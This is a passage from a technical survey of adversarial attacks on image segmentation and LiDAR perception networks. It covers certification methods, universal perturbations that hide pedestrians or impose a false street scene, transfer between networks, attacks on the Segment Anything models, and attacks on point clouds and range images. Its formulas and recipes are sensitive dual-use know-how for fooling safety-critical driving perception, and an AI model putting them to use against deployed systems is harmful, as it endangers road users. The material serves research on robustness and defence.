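Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted the method to segmentation, which posed two problems. One unstable pixel, perhaps on the border between a car and the road, would prevent certification of the whole label map. Each pixel's share is also a statistical estimate from a limited number of noisy copies, so it may be wrong. At an error rate of 0.1% per pixel, a Cityscapes image with 2.1 million pixels could contain about 2,000 false guarantees.

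Their algorithm, SegCertify, uses ten noisy copies of the image to guess each pixel's most frequent label, then counts how often that label appears in 100 fresh copies. A statistical test, tightened to allow for the number of pixels, checks whether the label's true share is above τ. The network abstains from labelling any pixel that fails. With a probability of at least 99.9%, the guarantees for all the remaining pixels hold at the same time.

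A larger radius needs more copies. If the true share were only 0.75, the chance of all 100 copies agreeing would be 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The simplest correction for 2.1 million tests requires a value below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a pixel on which all 100 copies agree passes. For τ = 0.95, the chance is 0.6%, so even a perfectly stable pixel cannot pass with 100 copies. Fischer, Baader and Vechev used 500 copies in that case.

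The test used 100 full-size Cityscapes images. An ordinary network reached 97% accuracy and 81% mIoU without any guarantee. With noise of σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.17, the certified network reached 88% accuracy and 59% mIoU and abstained on 11% of the pixels. Most of the loss came from training the network to handle noise, which by itself reduced mIoU to 57%. Certifying an image took 93 seconds, compared with half a second for a normal prediction.

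Abstention keeps the guarantee valid but makes headline figures easy to misread, because a network that abstained everywhere would never give a wrong certified label. Abstentions cluster where classes meet, and a small object consists largely of edges, so distant pedestrians may be among the first things to lose their certificate, much as small objects are the first to disappear under attack. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) names abstained pixels as a key limitation of the technique. One remedy, from *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), is to certify an unstable pixel for a broader class, such as vehicle instead of car.

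An attacker may also be able to cause abstentions. The theorem in the SegCertify paper states that a certified pixel's output stays the same within the radius. The proof supports the slightly weaker claim that the most frequent label stays the same. That label's share can still fall from above τ to just over one half, and the network would then abstain on the attacked image, though it would not output a different class.

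SegCertify also works on point clouds, with noise added to the coordinates instead of the colours. Fischer, Baader and Vechev tested it on ShapeNet, a collection of computer-designed objects whose parts the network must label. At the same σ and τ, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 81% to 62% with SegCertify, which abstained on 32% of the points. Point labels fluctuate more than pixel labels because noise can move a point to a different part of the object, while a pixel stays in place when its colour changes.

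### How small the certified perturbations are

A radius of 0.17 is tiny for a full-size Cityscapes image, which has 6.3 million colour values. Within that radius, an attacker can change about 1,900 of them by one 8-bit step each, or all of them by less than a fiftieth of a step. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a length of 79, more than 400 times the radius. The certificates therefore do not cover attacks at the budgets used to test PIR-AT, and PIR-AT's scores carry no guarantee at those budgets.

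A certificate also does not show that the label is correct. If the network labels a pedestrian as road in the clean image, that wrong label can be certified as strongly as a correct one.

Speed is the easier problem to solve. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built networks whose output cannot change faster than a fixed multiple L of the change in the input, a property called Lipschitz continuity. A correctly labelled pixel then keeps its label up to at least

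Rᵢ = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

With L = 1, the pedestrian pixel's scores of 3 and 2 would give a radius of 0.71. The bound becomes stronger when the attacker has to change many pixels at once, because the changes in the output share one budget. To flip a set of pixels, a perturbation of length ε must satisfy

Σ Rᵢ² ≤ ε²

If every pixel has a radius of 0.05, a perturbation of length 0.5 can flip at most 100 of them. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding them up from the smallest gives the largest number that could change, and therefore a guaranteed minimum pixel accuracy.

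This takes one run of the network and about 0.1 seconds for a 1024 × 1024 pixel Cityscapes image, with no random sampling and no abstentions. At a radius of 0.17, the guaranteed accuracy was 77.3%. SegCertify reached 84.8% with abstentions counted as errors, but needed 120 runs and about a minute per image. With 60 runs, it reached 38.9%.

Massena and colleagues also attacked their own networks, using photographs of cats and dogs, which gave an upper bound on worst-case accuracy to compare with the guaranteed minimum. The accuracy under attack was always above that minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbations grew. Part of the gap exists because the proof allows for any change in the output within the limit, including many that no image could produce. Part of it may be damage that a better attack could do.

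In a medical test, a network had to find polyps in endoscopy images. For perturbations up to a length of 0.1, the network provably misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels, which is far too weak a guarantee for a surgeon to rely on.

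## Perturbations that must work on unseen images or unknown networks

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image from the gradients of the network under attack. Outside a laboratory, an attacker may have neither the time to do this nor access to the network. A universal perturbation saves time because it is a single fixed pattern that works on images the attacker has never seen. An attacker without access to the network could try computing the perturbation on a substitute network. In experiments, universal perturbations have worked very well on the network that supplied the gradients. On other networks, the results depend mainly on how closely the two networks are related, and causing errors is much easier than controlling which errors occur.

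### One perturbation for a whole dataset

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered universal perturbations for image classifiers, and Metzen and colleagues extended the idea to segmentation. It was not obvious that this would work, because the pixels of even a single image compete for the same input values. The method is targeted PGD with one change, which is that each step follows the average gradient over m training images:

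Ξₜ₊₁ = Π( Ξₜ − α · sign( (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(xₖ + Ξₜ), y′ₖ) ) )

Ξ is the universal perturbation, xₖ is the k-th training image and y′ₖ is the label map the attacker wants for it. This average favours directions that work in most cases, as EOT's average over random operations does. The attack needs no human labels, because the attacker either picks a label map or edits the network's own predictions.

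Metzen and colleagues ran 60 steps of size 1 on the 0–255 scale. With all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, that takes about 180,000 forward and backward passes. The attacker does this computation only once, then adds the stored perturbation to each new image, which is fast enough for live video.

The main danger is overfitting. A perturbation for a 1024 × 512 image has about 1.6 million adjustable values, enough to fit peculiarities of the training images that never occur again. Metzen and colleagues therefore also tried tiling, which means optimising a smaller pattern and repeating it across the image. Two copies of a 512 × 512 tile fill the image, which halves the number of adjustable values. The attack averages the gradient over both copies as well as over the training images, so the pattern has to work on the left and right halves of the street scene.

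### A false street and missing pedestrians

In one experiment, Metzen and colleagues tried to make the network output the same false street scene for every input. They used the label map of an arbitrary Cityscapes image as the target and computed the perturbation without tiling. In another, they tried to remove all pedestrians from the output and leave the other labels unchanged. The targets were the network's own predictions, with each person pixel given the label of the nearest non-person pixel, as in the attack by Fischer and colleagues. They computed this perturbation using 512 × 512 tiles and the 1,700 training images that contain pedestrians.

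The network was an FCN with an IoU of 64.8%. The table gives percentages of pixels on validation images not used to compute the perturbations.

| Budget ε (0–255 scale) | False scene reached | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.9 | 34 | 94 |
| 5 | 80.3 | 81 | 85 |
| 10 | 91.0 | 92 | 86 |
| 20 | 96.3 | 93 | 87 |

Some of the agreement with the false scene is due to chance. Most Cityscapes images have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so even unrelated label maps match in many places. This probably accounts for part of the 60.9% at the smallest budget, but it can't explain 91%. Success on the training images was only slightly higher, at 92.7%, so the perturbation had hardly overfitted.

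The pattern looks like the false scene. It has mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target contains buildings and fences. When Metzen and colleagues gave the network the perturbation without a photograph, the output strongly resembled the target. They suggest the attack exploits a useful property of these networks, their tolerance of changes in contrast, so that a faint edge in the perturbation can affect the output more than a strong edge in the photograph.

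Hiding pedestrians is a different task, because the correct output changes with every image. People also cover few pixels, so an ordinary average loss mostly rewards leaving the background alone. Metzen and colleagues gave the two groups of pixels different weights:

L = (1/N) · [ ω Σ_{person} ℓᵢ + (1 − ω) Σ_{other} ℓᵢ ]

With the unweighted loss, the perturbation hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels and kept 96% of the background. With ω = 0.9999, which makes each person pixel count about 10,000 times as much as any other pixel, it hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels and kept 86% of the background, as shown in the table. The same perturbation hid practically all pedestrian pixels on the training images, so the 8% it missed on unseen images is due to overfitting. Smaller tiles hid more pedestrians but disturbed the background more.

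The attack preserves 86% of the background, but the other 14% amounts to roughly 70,000 pixels per image. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting label maps look patchy and would probably make a human observer suspicious.

Both perturbations also worked on CamVid, another set of street scenes filmed from a car, although neither had been fitted to it. The false scene appeared on 78% of the pixels. The other perturbation hid 84.5% of the pedestrian pixels and kept 79.6% of the background.

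### Wrong labels transfer better than chosen ones

Metzen and colleagues then added the false-scene perturbation to the input of a PSPNet, whose gradients they had not used to compute it. The PSPNet's IoU on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%. But the IoU between its output and the false scene was only 9.5%, so the perturbation disrupted the correct segmentation without producing the false scene.

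Part of the reason is that, with 19 classes, an untargeted attack on a pixel can succeed with any of 18 wrong labels, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. The strength of the perturbation's effect also matters. For example, the pedestrian pixel has scores of 3 for person, 2 for road and 0 for car, and the attacker wants it labeled car. On the attacker's own network, the perturbation lowers the person score by 2 and raises the car score by 3, so car wins with 3, against 2 for road and 1 for person. Another network might have the same clean scores but respond only 60% as strongly. Its scores would become 1.8 for person, 2 for road and 1.8 for car, so it would label the pixel road, which is an error but not the one the attacker intended.

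Arnab and colleagues measured transfer on Pascal VOC with perturbations computed for DeepLab v2 with a ResNet backbone. They varied the size at which this network processed the image during the attack. The table shows what percentage of its clean IoU each attacked network kept at a perturbation budget of 8. FGSM was untargeted, while PGD targeted the least likely class.

| Attacked network | FGSM, half size | FGSM, full size | FGSM, three sizes | PGD, half size | PGD, full size | PGD, three sizes |
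|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2, ResNet, half size | 37.3 | 84.8 | 60.3 | 18.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet, full size | 93.6 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 100.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| DeepLab v2, VGG16 | 94.3 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
| FCN8s, VGG16 | 94.7 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 98.4 | 84.9 | 78.5 |
| FCN8s, ResNet | 94.0 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 74.1 |

Perturbations computed at half size did almost nothing to the other architectures, which process the image at full size. Perturbations computed at all three sizes at once transferred best to those architectures, presumably because a pattern that works at several sizes depends less on the details of any one size. Even so, the best transferred PGD perturbation left FCN8s on ResNet with 74.1% of its score, while a direct attack left 26.4%.

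PGD was much stronger than FGSM on the network that supplied the gradients, but weaker on the other architectures. Arnab and colleagues note that earlier work on image classifiers had found the same. Unlike FGSM, the PGD attack had a target as well as multiple steps, so some of the difference may arise because targeted attacks are generally harder to transfer.

*Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, by Chen, Wang and Crandall, reports that targeted attacks do transfer between networks. The attack uses a generator, a second network that produces a perturbation for each photograph in a single pass. On Cityscapes, a small generator caused 74.7% of the pixels on people and riders to be labelled as their surroundings and preserved 91.4% of the other labels. A larger generator, trained against a DeepLabV3+ with a MobileNet backbone, reached 84.4% "overall success"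 on that network and 89.2% on a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone.

An attack that works better on a network it was not trained against would be surprising. The paper does not make clear how overall success combines manipulated and preserved pixels. If it pools them, the background dominates, and a perturbation that changed nothing would also score well. The two networks also share the DeepLabV3+ design, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated networks.

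### Related networks share weaknesses

Xie and colleagues varied the relationship between the two networks more systematically, using perturbations from their DAG algorithm. The table gives mIoU on 736 Pascal VOC images. The second FCN-VGG has the same architecture as the first but a somewhat larger training set.

| Perturbation computed on | FCN-VGG | FCN-VGG, larger training set | DeepLab, VGG16 | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
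|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| FCN-AlexNet | 64.8 | 66.5 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
| FCN-VGG | 4.1 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 74.0 |
| Sum of both perturbations | 4.2 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 73.3 |

Perturbations generated on FCN-VGG severely degraded a closely related network and considerably degraded a DeepLab with the same VGG16 backbone, but lowered the score of the ResNet version by only two points. Perturbations generated on FCN-AlexNet had almost no effect on any of the four networks, even though FCN-VGG has the same FCN design. The backbone therefore seems to matter more for transfer than the layers that turn its features into a label map.

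Xie and colleagues explain this by assuming that different architectures produce roughly orthogonal perturbations, meaning that a perturbation r_A for network A hardly changes the output of network B:

f_B(x + r_A) ≈ f_B(x)

If this holds, an attacker can defeat both networks by adding the two perturbations. The sum did bring both FCN-AlexNet and FCN-VGG below 5%, but against the DeepLab networks it was only about a point better than the FCN-VGG perturbation alone. Adding perturbations therefore helps much less against an unknown network than against known ones.

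Combining perturbations from more networks helped somewhat more in a test on object detection, where the network draws boxes around objects. Xie and colleagues added up perturbations made with two detectors and two segmentation networks, then applied the sum to R-FCN, a detector they had not used to make them. R-FCN's score on 110 images fell from 80.2% to 64.5%, while the best single perturbation lowered it to 73.9%.

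Because DAG's changes are typically smaller than one 8-bit step, the table shows how very small perturbations transfer. Larger budgets allow much more.

### SegTrans and the role of context

*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, October 2025) gives two reasons why perturbations transfer poorly between segmentation networks. First, these networks use context, so if a perturbation damages the features of a motorcycle, the network can still label it correctly from the rider above it. Second, the perturbation fits the image features that the substitute network relies on most. Heat maps showed that the most influential regions of the same photograph differed among four architectures.

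Their remedy is to hide most of the context while computing the perturbation:

1. Divide the image into 16 equal cells.
2. In each cell, keep one randomly placed square with sides of 32 pixels, and set everything outside the squares to zero.
3. Repeat this to obtain five different masked copies, and add up the losses on all of them.
4. Take a step that raises the total loss, then draw new squares for the next step.

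The quantity the attack raises is

Σⱼ CE( f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y )

where CE is cross-entropy and the mask mⱼ is 1 inside the squares of the j-th copy and 0 elsewhere. In a 512 × 512 image, the squares of one copy cover about 6% of the area. The perturbation has to work on isolated fragments and can't depend on one particular arrangement of the scene.

The next table gives mIoU at a budget of 8/255, calculated from the drops Song and colleagues report. Each attack computes its perturbations on an FCN, with a ResNet-50 backbone for the DeepLabV3+ columns and a MobileNet backbone for the PSPNet columns. EBAD, the strongest earlier transfer attack according to the paper, combines several substitute networks.

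| Attack | DeepLabV3+, Pascal VOC | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | PSPNet, Pascal VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 64.1 | 71.5 | 60.6 |
| PGD | 37.7 | 19.8 | 47.8 | 41.9 |
| CosPGD | 36.5 | 16.5 | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| EBAD | 25.7 | 10.3 | 32.8 | 22.3 |
| SegTrans | 13.0 | 3.5 | 28.4 | 11.1 |

Across all 12 comparisons, SegTrans lowered mIoU by 8.55 points more on average than EBAD did. Even plain PGD transferred well here, halving DeepLabV3+'s score on Pascal VOC.

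Some of SegTrans's advantage may come from larger changes to the image rather than from its masks. All the attacks had the same limit on the largest change, but SegTrans used more of it than PGD or EBAD. Song and colleagues report that the signal-to-noise ratio of the attacked images averages 30.6 decibels for SegTrans and about 37.8 for both PGD and EBAD. The typical change is therefore about 7.5 steps out of 255 for SegTrans, nearly the maximum allowed, and about 3.3 for the other two. MI-FGSM and another older attack also used most of the allowed change, and both transferred better than PGD. Comparing the attacks at equal average size would show how much the masks contribute.

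The evidence that context helps networks resist perturbations made for other networks is only suggestive. Attacks succeeded more often when Song and colleagues removed the background around the objects, but a network without background has less information and may be easier to mislead for that reason alone. The explanation also seems to contradict Nakka and Salzmann, who found that context makes networks more vulnerable. Both can be true, because an attacker with the gradients can use the surroundings to make the network mislabel the object, whereas a perturbation from another network may leave the surroundings mostly intact, so that they still support the correct label.

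Song and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that the choice of substitute network makes little difference. Against the DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on Pascal VOC, SegTrans left 40.6% mIoU when the substitute FCN had a MobileNet backbone, 13.0% with ResNet-50 and 2.1% with ResNet-101. A shared backbone still made the biggest difference, eight years after the experiments of Xie and colleagues.

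### Masks without class labels

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes an image and a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask of that object. It outputs a single value for each pixel, and the pixel belongs to the mask if the value is above zero. The mask has no class label, such as person or car, so an attacker can't turn one class into another. Attackers usually try to push the values inside the object below zero so that the mask disappears.

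The attacker also doesn't know where the user will click. A perturbation that works for a point on a pedestrian's coat may fail for a box around the whole body, so a practical attack has to work for many prompts as well as many images. Papers on these models report mIoU as the average overlap between predicted and true masks, rather than as an average over classes.

SAM 2 extends SAM to video. The user prompts the model on the first frame, and it follows the object through later frames using a memory of features from earlier ones. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, found that DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for the original model, cut SAM's average score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. Perturbing a single frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, because the stored features kept the mask in place. Perturbing the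 earlier frames in memory as well made the segmentation noticeably worse.

Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, therefore adds one fixed perturbation to every frame. It pursues three aims at once:

- move the mask values of objects towards background
- make the features of each attacked frame differ from those of the clean frame
- make the features of consecutive attacked frames differ from each other, so that the memory no longer matches the current frame.

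To avoid dependence on one prompt, the attack divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

With point prompts, UAP-SAM2 reduced the smallest SAM 2 model to 37.0% mIoU on videos from YouTube-VOS, 42.5% on DAVIS and 33.7% on MOSE. Without an attack, mIoU averaged above 76% across the videos and images in the study. Zhou and colleagues also recomputed seven older attacks on SAM 2, and the best of these left 42.6%, 52.3% and 50.8% on the same three datasets. DarkSAM was still weak when recomputed, leaving between 52% and 68%. On single images from DAVIS, which have no sequence to disrupt, UAP-SAM2 was only 0.1 points better than the best older attack.

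### Attacks on SAM 3 and its concept prompts

SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and returns a mask for every matching object in the image. It has to decide whether the concept is present at all. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, published in August 2026, aimed their attack at this decision. SAM 3 scores each candidate mask i as

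sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

Here σ converts a raw score into a probability, ℓᵢ is the raw score of candidate i, and p is the raw score for whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Wang and colleagues keep only candidates with sᵢ above 0.5. If a bus has a candidate probability of 0.9 and the presence probability is 0.95, its score is 0.86 and its mask stays. If the presence probability falls to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45 and the mask disappears. The masks of all other buses in the image disappear too, because no candidate can then score above 0.5.

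The attack, called UCD, lowers the ten highest scores, shrinks the surviving masks, moves them away from their clean positions and changes the image features that all prompts share. Wang and colleagues computed the perturbation from just 100 images with up to four noun phrases each. They measured average precision (AP), which is higher when a model finds the right objects with accurate masks. A budget of 8/255 reduced the average AP over five datasets from 59.4% to 18.7%, while a budget of 4/255 reduced it only to 56.7%.

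The presence score was a poor target by itself. Attacking it alone left AP at 57.3%, attacking only the candidate scores left it at 37.5%, and attacking the product of the two gave the full effect. Removing the change to the shared features weakened UCD more than removing any other part. GRAT, an older attack on SAM that Wang and colleagues adapted to SAM 3, left AP at 21.8%, so the parts designed for SAM 3 lowered it by only about three more points.

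The UCD perturbation reduced SAM 3.1's AP from 45.8% to 13.7% without being recomputed. SAM 3.1 is closely related to the model it was computed on and has the same kind of presence score, so this is transfer within a model family. The perturbation also affected video through the model's memory. When Wang and colleagues attacked the first 14 frames of a 15-frame clip, AP on the clean last frame fell by 10.4 points.

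They also tried to defend the model by retraining its final layers on attacked images. The old perturbation then reduced AP to 20.8%, while a new one computed against the retrained model reduced it only to 32.3%. An attack that takes the defence into account should do at least as well as one that ignores it, so the new perturbation was not the strongest possible. The retrained model's worst-case AP is at most 20.8%.

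*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) describes AdvPCS, which uses one perturbation against point, box and text prompts. During optimisation, AdvPCS tries several versions of each prompt: paraphrases from a language model, boxes enlarged by 15% or 30%, and points at the left, centre and right of the object. It then optimises the perturbation against the version with the highest detection score, which is the hardest to defeat, and pushes both the presence score and the candidate scores towards a probability of 1%. For video, it also makes the frame-to-frame changes in the model's memory diverge from those in the clean video.

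At a budget of 10/255, AdvPCS reduced the average mIoU of SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and the smaller EfficientSAM3 from 70.2% to 4.6% on SA-CO videos with text prompts. This is the most favourable case for the attacker, because the attack's training videos also came from SA-CO. On YouTube-VOS, which was not used in training the attack, the average fell from 75.8% to 17.5% with point prompts and from 77.9% to 37.3% with box prompts. A box gives the model the object's location and size, which may be why the attack is less effective against box prompts.

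Both studies of SAM 3 adapted UAP-SAM2 for comparison, but they got very different results. Wang and colleagues found that it hardly worked, lowering AP only from 59.4% to 56.8%. In the AdvPCS study it was the strongest competing attack, lowering mIoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. AP and mIoU measure different things, but the training conditions also differed greatly. Wang and colleagues used 100 images, two updates per image and a budget of 8/255, whereas the AdvPCS study used 1,500 frames, 15 passes through them and a budget of 10/255. UCD itself was nearly harmless at 4/255 and highly damaging at 8/255, so an adapted attack may perform poorly only because it had too little training or too small a budget.

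### What transfer means for an attacker

An attacker without access to a network needs a substitute, and the experiments suggest looking for one with the same backbone. Such a substitute is often easy to find, because many developers start from the same few public backbones. A company that builds its segmentation network on a published ResNet therefore gains only limited protection from keeping its weights secret. Controlling which labels the network assigns is much harder. An attacker can expect to wreck the output of a related network, but has little reason to expect that it will label a particular pedestrian as road.

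A network that withstands a transferred perturbation may still be vulnerable to a direct attack. The DeepLab network on ResNet-101 lost only two points to perturbations computed on FCN-VGG, yet PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced a similar network to 13.1% mIoU with access to its gradients. Transfer tests therefore measure robustness only against attackers who lack access to the network and compute their perturbations on a particular substitute.

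All of this transfer was between networks that process camera images. Their architectures, datasets and tasks differed, and some inputs were video, but each network received a grid of colour values to which the attacker could add the same array of numbers.

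## Why a pixel perturbation has no direct counterpart in a laser scan

A perturbation computed for a colour image cannot be added directly to a laser scan, but PGD can attack the scan once the attacker replaces the parts of the method that assume an image. These parts differ depending on whether the network takes raw points, voxels or a range image.

### What PGD relies on in an image

Four properties of photographs make PGD easy to run:

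- The input is a fixed grid. The number of values stays the same during the attack, and each value keeps its place.
- The attacker can change every value independently of the others, by any amount within the budget.
- The largest single change is a rough guide to whether a person would notice the perturbation.
- Every step from the input to the class scores is differentiable, so each value has a usable gradient.

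### Raw points

*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Xiang, Qi and Li, 2018) gives three reasons why image attacks do not suit raw points. The points have no regular grid of values to alter slightly, an attacker can add new points anywhere in space, and the usual norms do not fit data whose number of points varies.

The first reason matters least, because an attacker who only moves existing points can treat a point's three coordinates much like a pixel's three colour values. The list of points has no meaningful order, but this does not hinder the attack, because reordering the points reorders their gradients in the same way.

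The projection step does need a small change. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, limit the straight-line distance that each point moves. With a budget of 5 cm, a displacement of (3, 4, 12) cm is too long at 13 cm, so the attack scales it down to about (1.2, 1.5, 4.6) cm. Clipping each coordinate separately, as is done for colours, would give (3, 4, 5) cm, which is still too long at about 7 cm.

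Adding and deleting points is harder, because a point either exists or does not, so there is no gradient to follow. Xiang and colleagues add points by placing copies on top of existing ones, moving the copies with gradient steps, and discarding any that hardly move. They attacked the version of PointNet that gives a whole object one label. PointNet keeps only the maximum of each feature across all points, so a copy does not change the output until it moves. Points that supply no maximum have no gradient, so the attack places its copies on points that do.

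Zhang and colleagues delete points over ten rounds. In each round, they rank the remaining points by the length of their gradients and remove the highest-ranked ones. This is an approximation, since a gradient predicts the effect of moving a point slightly, not of removing it.

### Distances between sets of points

Suppose an attacker swaps the list positions of two points that are 10 metres apart. The scan is unchanged, but a norm that compares the lists entry by entry gives a change of 10 metres. If the attacker adds a point, the lists have different lengths and the norm is undefined. Such a norm requires both clouds to have the same number of points and a known pairing between them (Zhang, 2024, *Eidos*).

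Distances between sets avoid this by comparing each point with its nearest neighbour in the other scan. The two most common are

Chamfer(X, X′) = (1/|X′|) Σ_{p′ in X′} min_{p in X} ‖p′ − p‖

Hausdorff(X, X′) = max_{p′ in X′} min_{p in X} ‖p′ − p‖

where X is the clean scan, X′ the attacked one and |X′| its number of points. Definitions vary. Xiang and colleagues square the distances, while Zhang, Hou and Yuan add a second average, taken from the clean points to the attacked ones. Without this second term, deletions would cost nothing, because every remaining point still coincides with a clean one.

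The Chamfer distance also stays small when points slide along a surface. If points sit 10 cm apart along a wall and each moves 10 cm to its neighbour's place, an entry-by-entry norm measures a change of 10 cm per point, but the Chamfer distance is close to zero because the wall keeps its shape. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) prefers the Chamfer distance because ordinary norms do not encourage shifts along a surface.

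Because the Chamfer distance is an average, it can stay small even when a few points move far. In a scan of 100,000 points, moving a single point to a spot 5 metres from any other gives a Chamfer distance of 0.05 mm. Moving every point 1 cm away from its surface gives about 1 cm, 200 times as much. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) therefore adds the Hausdorff distance, which would be 5 metres for the stray point. In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023), an attack with a Chamfer limit of 30 cm exploited the averaging by moving only a few points a long way.

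None of these distances measures what a person would notice. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that this does not matter because people do not look at point clouds. They replace the norm with the limits of the attacker's equipment, such as a maximum of 200 fake points. Those limits suit attacks that fire a laser at the scanner, but a limit on distance is still useful for testing how a network handles small errors.

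Zhang, Hou and Yuan argue that their attacks are plausible even without an attacker, since real scanners make range errors. This justifies the size of the perturbations but not their pattern, because ordinary measurement errors do not line up with a network's gradient. In image segmentation, the perturbations of Xie and colleagues did almost no damage once their pattern was shuffled.

### Voxels and missing gradients

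A voxel network assigns each point to a box by rounding its coordinates down, so the point's box number stays constant until the point crosses a boundary, then jumps. The derivative of the box number is zero inside the box and undefined at the boundary, so an attacker cannot use the gradient to find which points to push across.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which sorted points into vertical cells and computed features such as the number of points in each. The paper replaces the count with a soft version that changes smoothly and so has a gradient. Along one axis, with positions measured in cell widths, a point at 10.3 adds 0.7 to cell 10 and 0.3 to cell 11. If the point moves to 10.4, it adds 0.6 and 0.4. In three dimensions, each point divides its contribution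 among eight cells.

The soft count only approximates the whole-number count that Apollo uses, so an object that works against the approximation may fail against the real system. Cao and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using a steeper function whose values are closer to the true counts. However, a steeper function is also flatter away from the boundary, which leaves less gradient there.

Many other networks represent each voxel by the average coordinates of its points instead of a count. An average is differentiable, but Zhang, Hou and Yuan identify two remaining problems. First, all points in a voxel have the same gradient, so the attack pushes them in the same direction. This does not limit the attack if the voxel holds only one point. Second, and more seriously, a moved point may end up in a different voxel, a change that the gradient does not capture.

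They tested this on SECOND, a network that draws 3D boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists, using scans from the driving dataset KITTI. The voxels were 5 cm wide and 10 cm high. The table gives the detection score after a PGD attack as a percentage of the score on clean scans.

| Treatment of the moved points | Budget 5 cm | Budget 7 cm | Budget 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old voxels | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
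| Compute new voxels | 101.8 | 103.2 | 93.8 |
| Compute new voxels, reverse the perturbation | 92.0 | 85.7 | 70.8 |

If the voxels from the original scan are reused, the attack has almost no effect, because the network also uses each voxel's position, and those positions don't change. Computing new voxels is the realistic case, since a working system would build them from the attacked scan. With new voxels, the attack slightly improves detection at the two smaller budgets. Reversing its direction makes it much more damaging.

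When an attack works better with its direction reversed, the gradient has become a poor guide to how the points should move, so the weakness of the ordinary attack is not evidence that the network is robust. A movement of 10 cm along one axis always takes a point out of a 5 cm voxel, but takes it out of a 20 cm voxel only half the time. Consistent with this, the ordinary direction worked better than the reversed one with 20 cm voxels, leaving 89.6% of the score rather than 101.8%. An attack whose gradient accounts for changes of voxel, as the soft count does, might do more damage than either.

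### Range images and a shift of two centimetres

A range image puts the laser scan back on a fixed grid, and a network that takes one as input is differentiable in the same way as an image network. Bouras, Makris and colleagues (2026) could therefore run FGSM and SegPGD directly on range images in *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*. The main difference from a photograph is how many values the attacker can choose freely.

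Each beam measures one distance and usually an intensity. A grid of 64 × 2048 cells has 131,072 distances, compared with about 1.6 million colour values in a 1024 × 512 photograph. Networks often receive x, y and z for each cell as well, but these follow from the distance d and the fixed direction of the beam, a vector r of length 1:

(x, y, z) = d · r

If PGD treats all the channels as independent, it may raise x and lower d in the same cell, even though no point in space has that combination. An attacker who wants a consistent scan can change only d and recompute the coordinates. The gradient for that one number is

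dL/dd = ∂L/∂d + rₓ ∂L/∂x + r_y ∂L/∂y + r_z ∂L/∂z

The grid causes further trouble when the attacker moves points in 3D and then projects them. Take a point on a pedestrian straight ahead of the scanner, 20 metres away. With 2,048 columns per turn, each cell there is

2π · 20 m / 2048 ≈ 6.1 cm

wide. If the attacker moves the point 2 cm sideways, it stays in its cell about two times out of three, depending on where in the cell it started. Its new distance is

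√(20² + 0.02²) ≈ 20.00001 m

so the stored range grows by a hundredth of a millimetre. Moving the same point 2 cm along the beam changes the range by the full 2 cm, which is 2,000 times as much.

The gradient of the distance d gives the same result. At a point p, it is p/d, which points along the beam. A sideways movement is perpendicular to this gradient, so it has no first-order effect on the distance.

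If the point crosses into the next cell, the result depends on the surroundings. On a flat wall, the new cell receives almost the same distance as before, and the old one may become empty. At the edge of the pedestrian, a cell that held the distance to the wall behind may now hold the distance to the pedestrian, which is several metres shorter. Rounding therefore suppresses most small sideways movements and greatly magnifies a few, and the gradient predicts neither effect.

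The sideways shift still changes the input of a network that also receives x, y and z, because y changes by 2 cm even if the point stays in its cell. The projection removes the shift only from the range channel, so how much of a 3D perturbation reaches the network depends on which channels it uses.

This example may partly explain why attacking 3D points did only about half as much damage as attacking the range image in the 2025 tests by Gkillas and colleagues. Besides the loss from rounding, a 3D attack that does not favour the beam direction wastes much of its budget, because a displacement in a random direction changes the distance to the sensor by only half its length on average. An attack that computes its gradient through the projection could avoid that waste.

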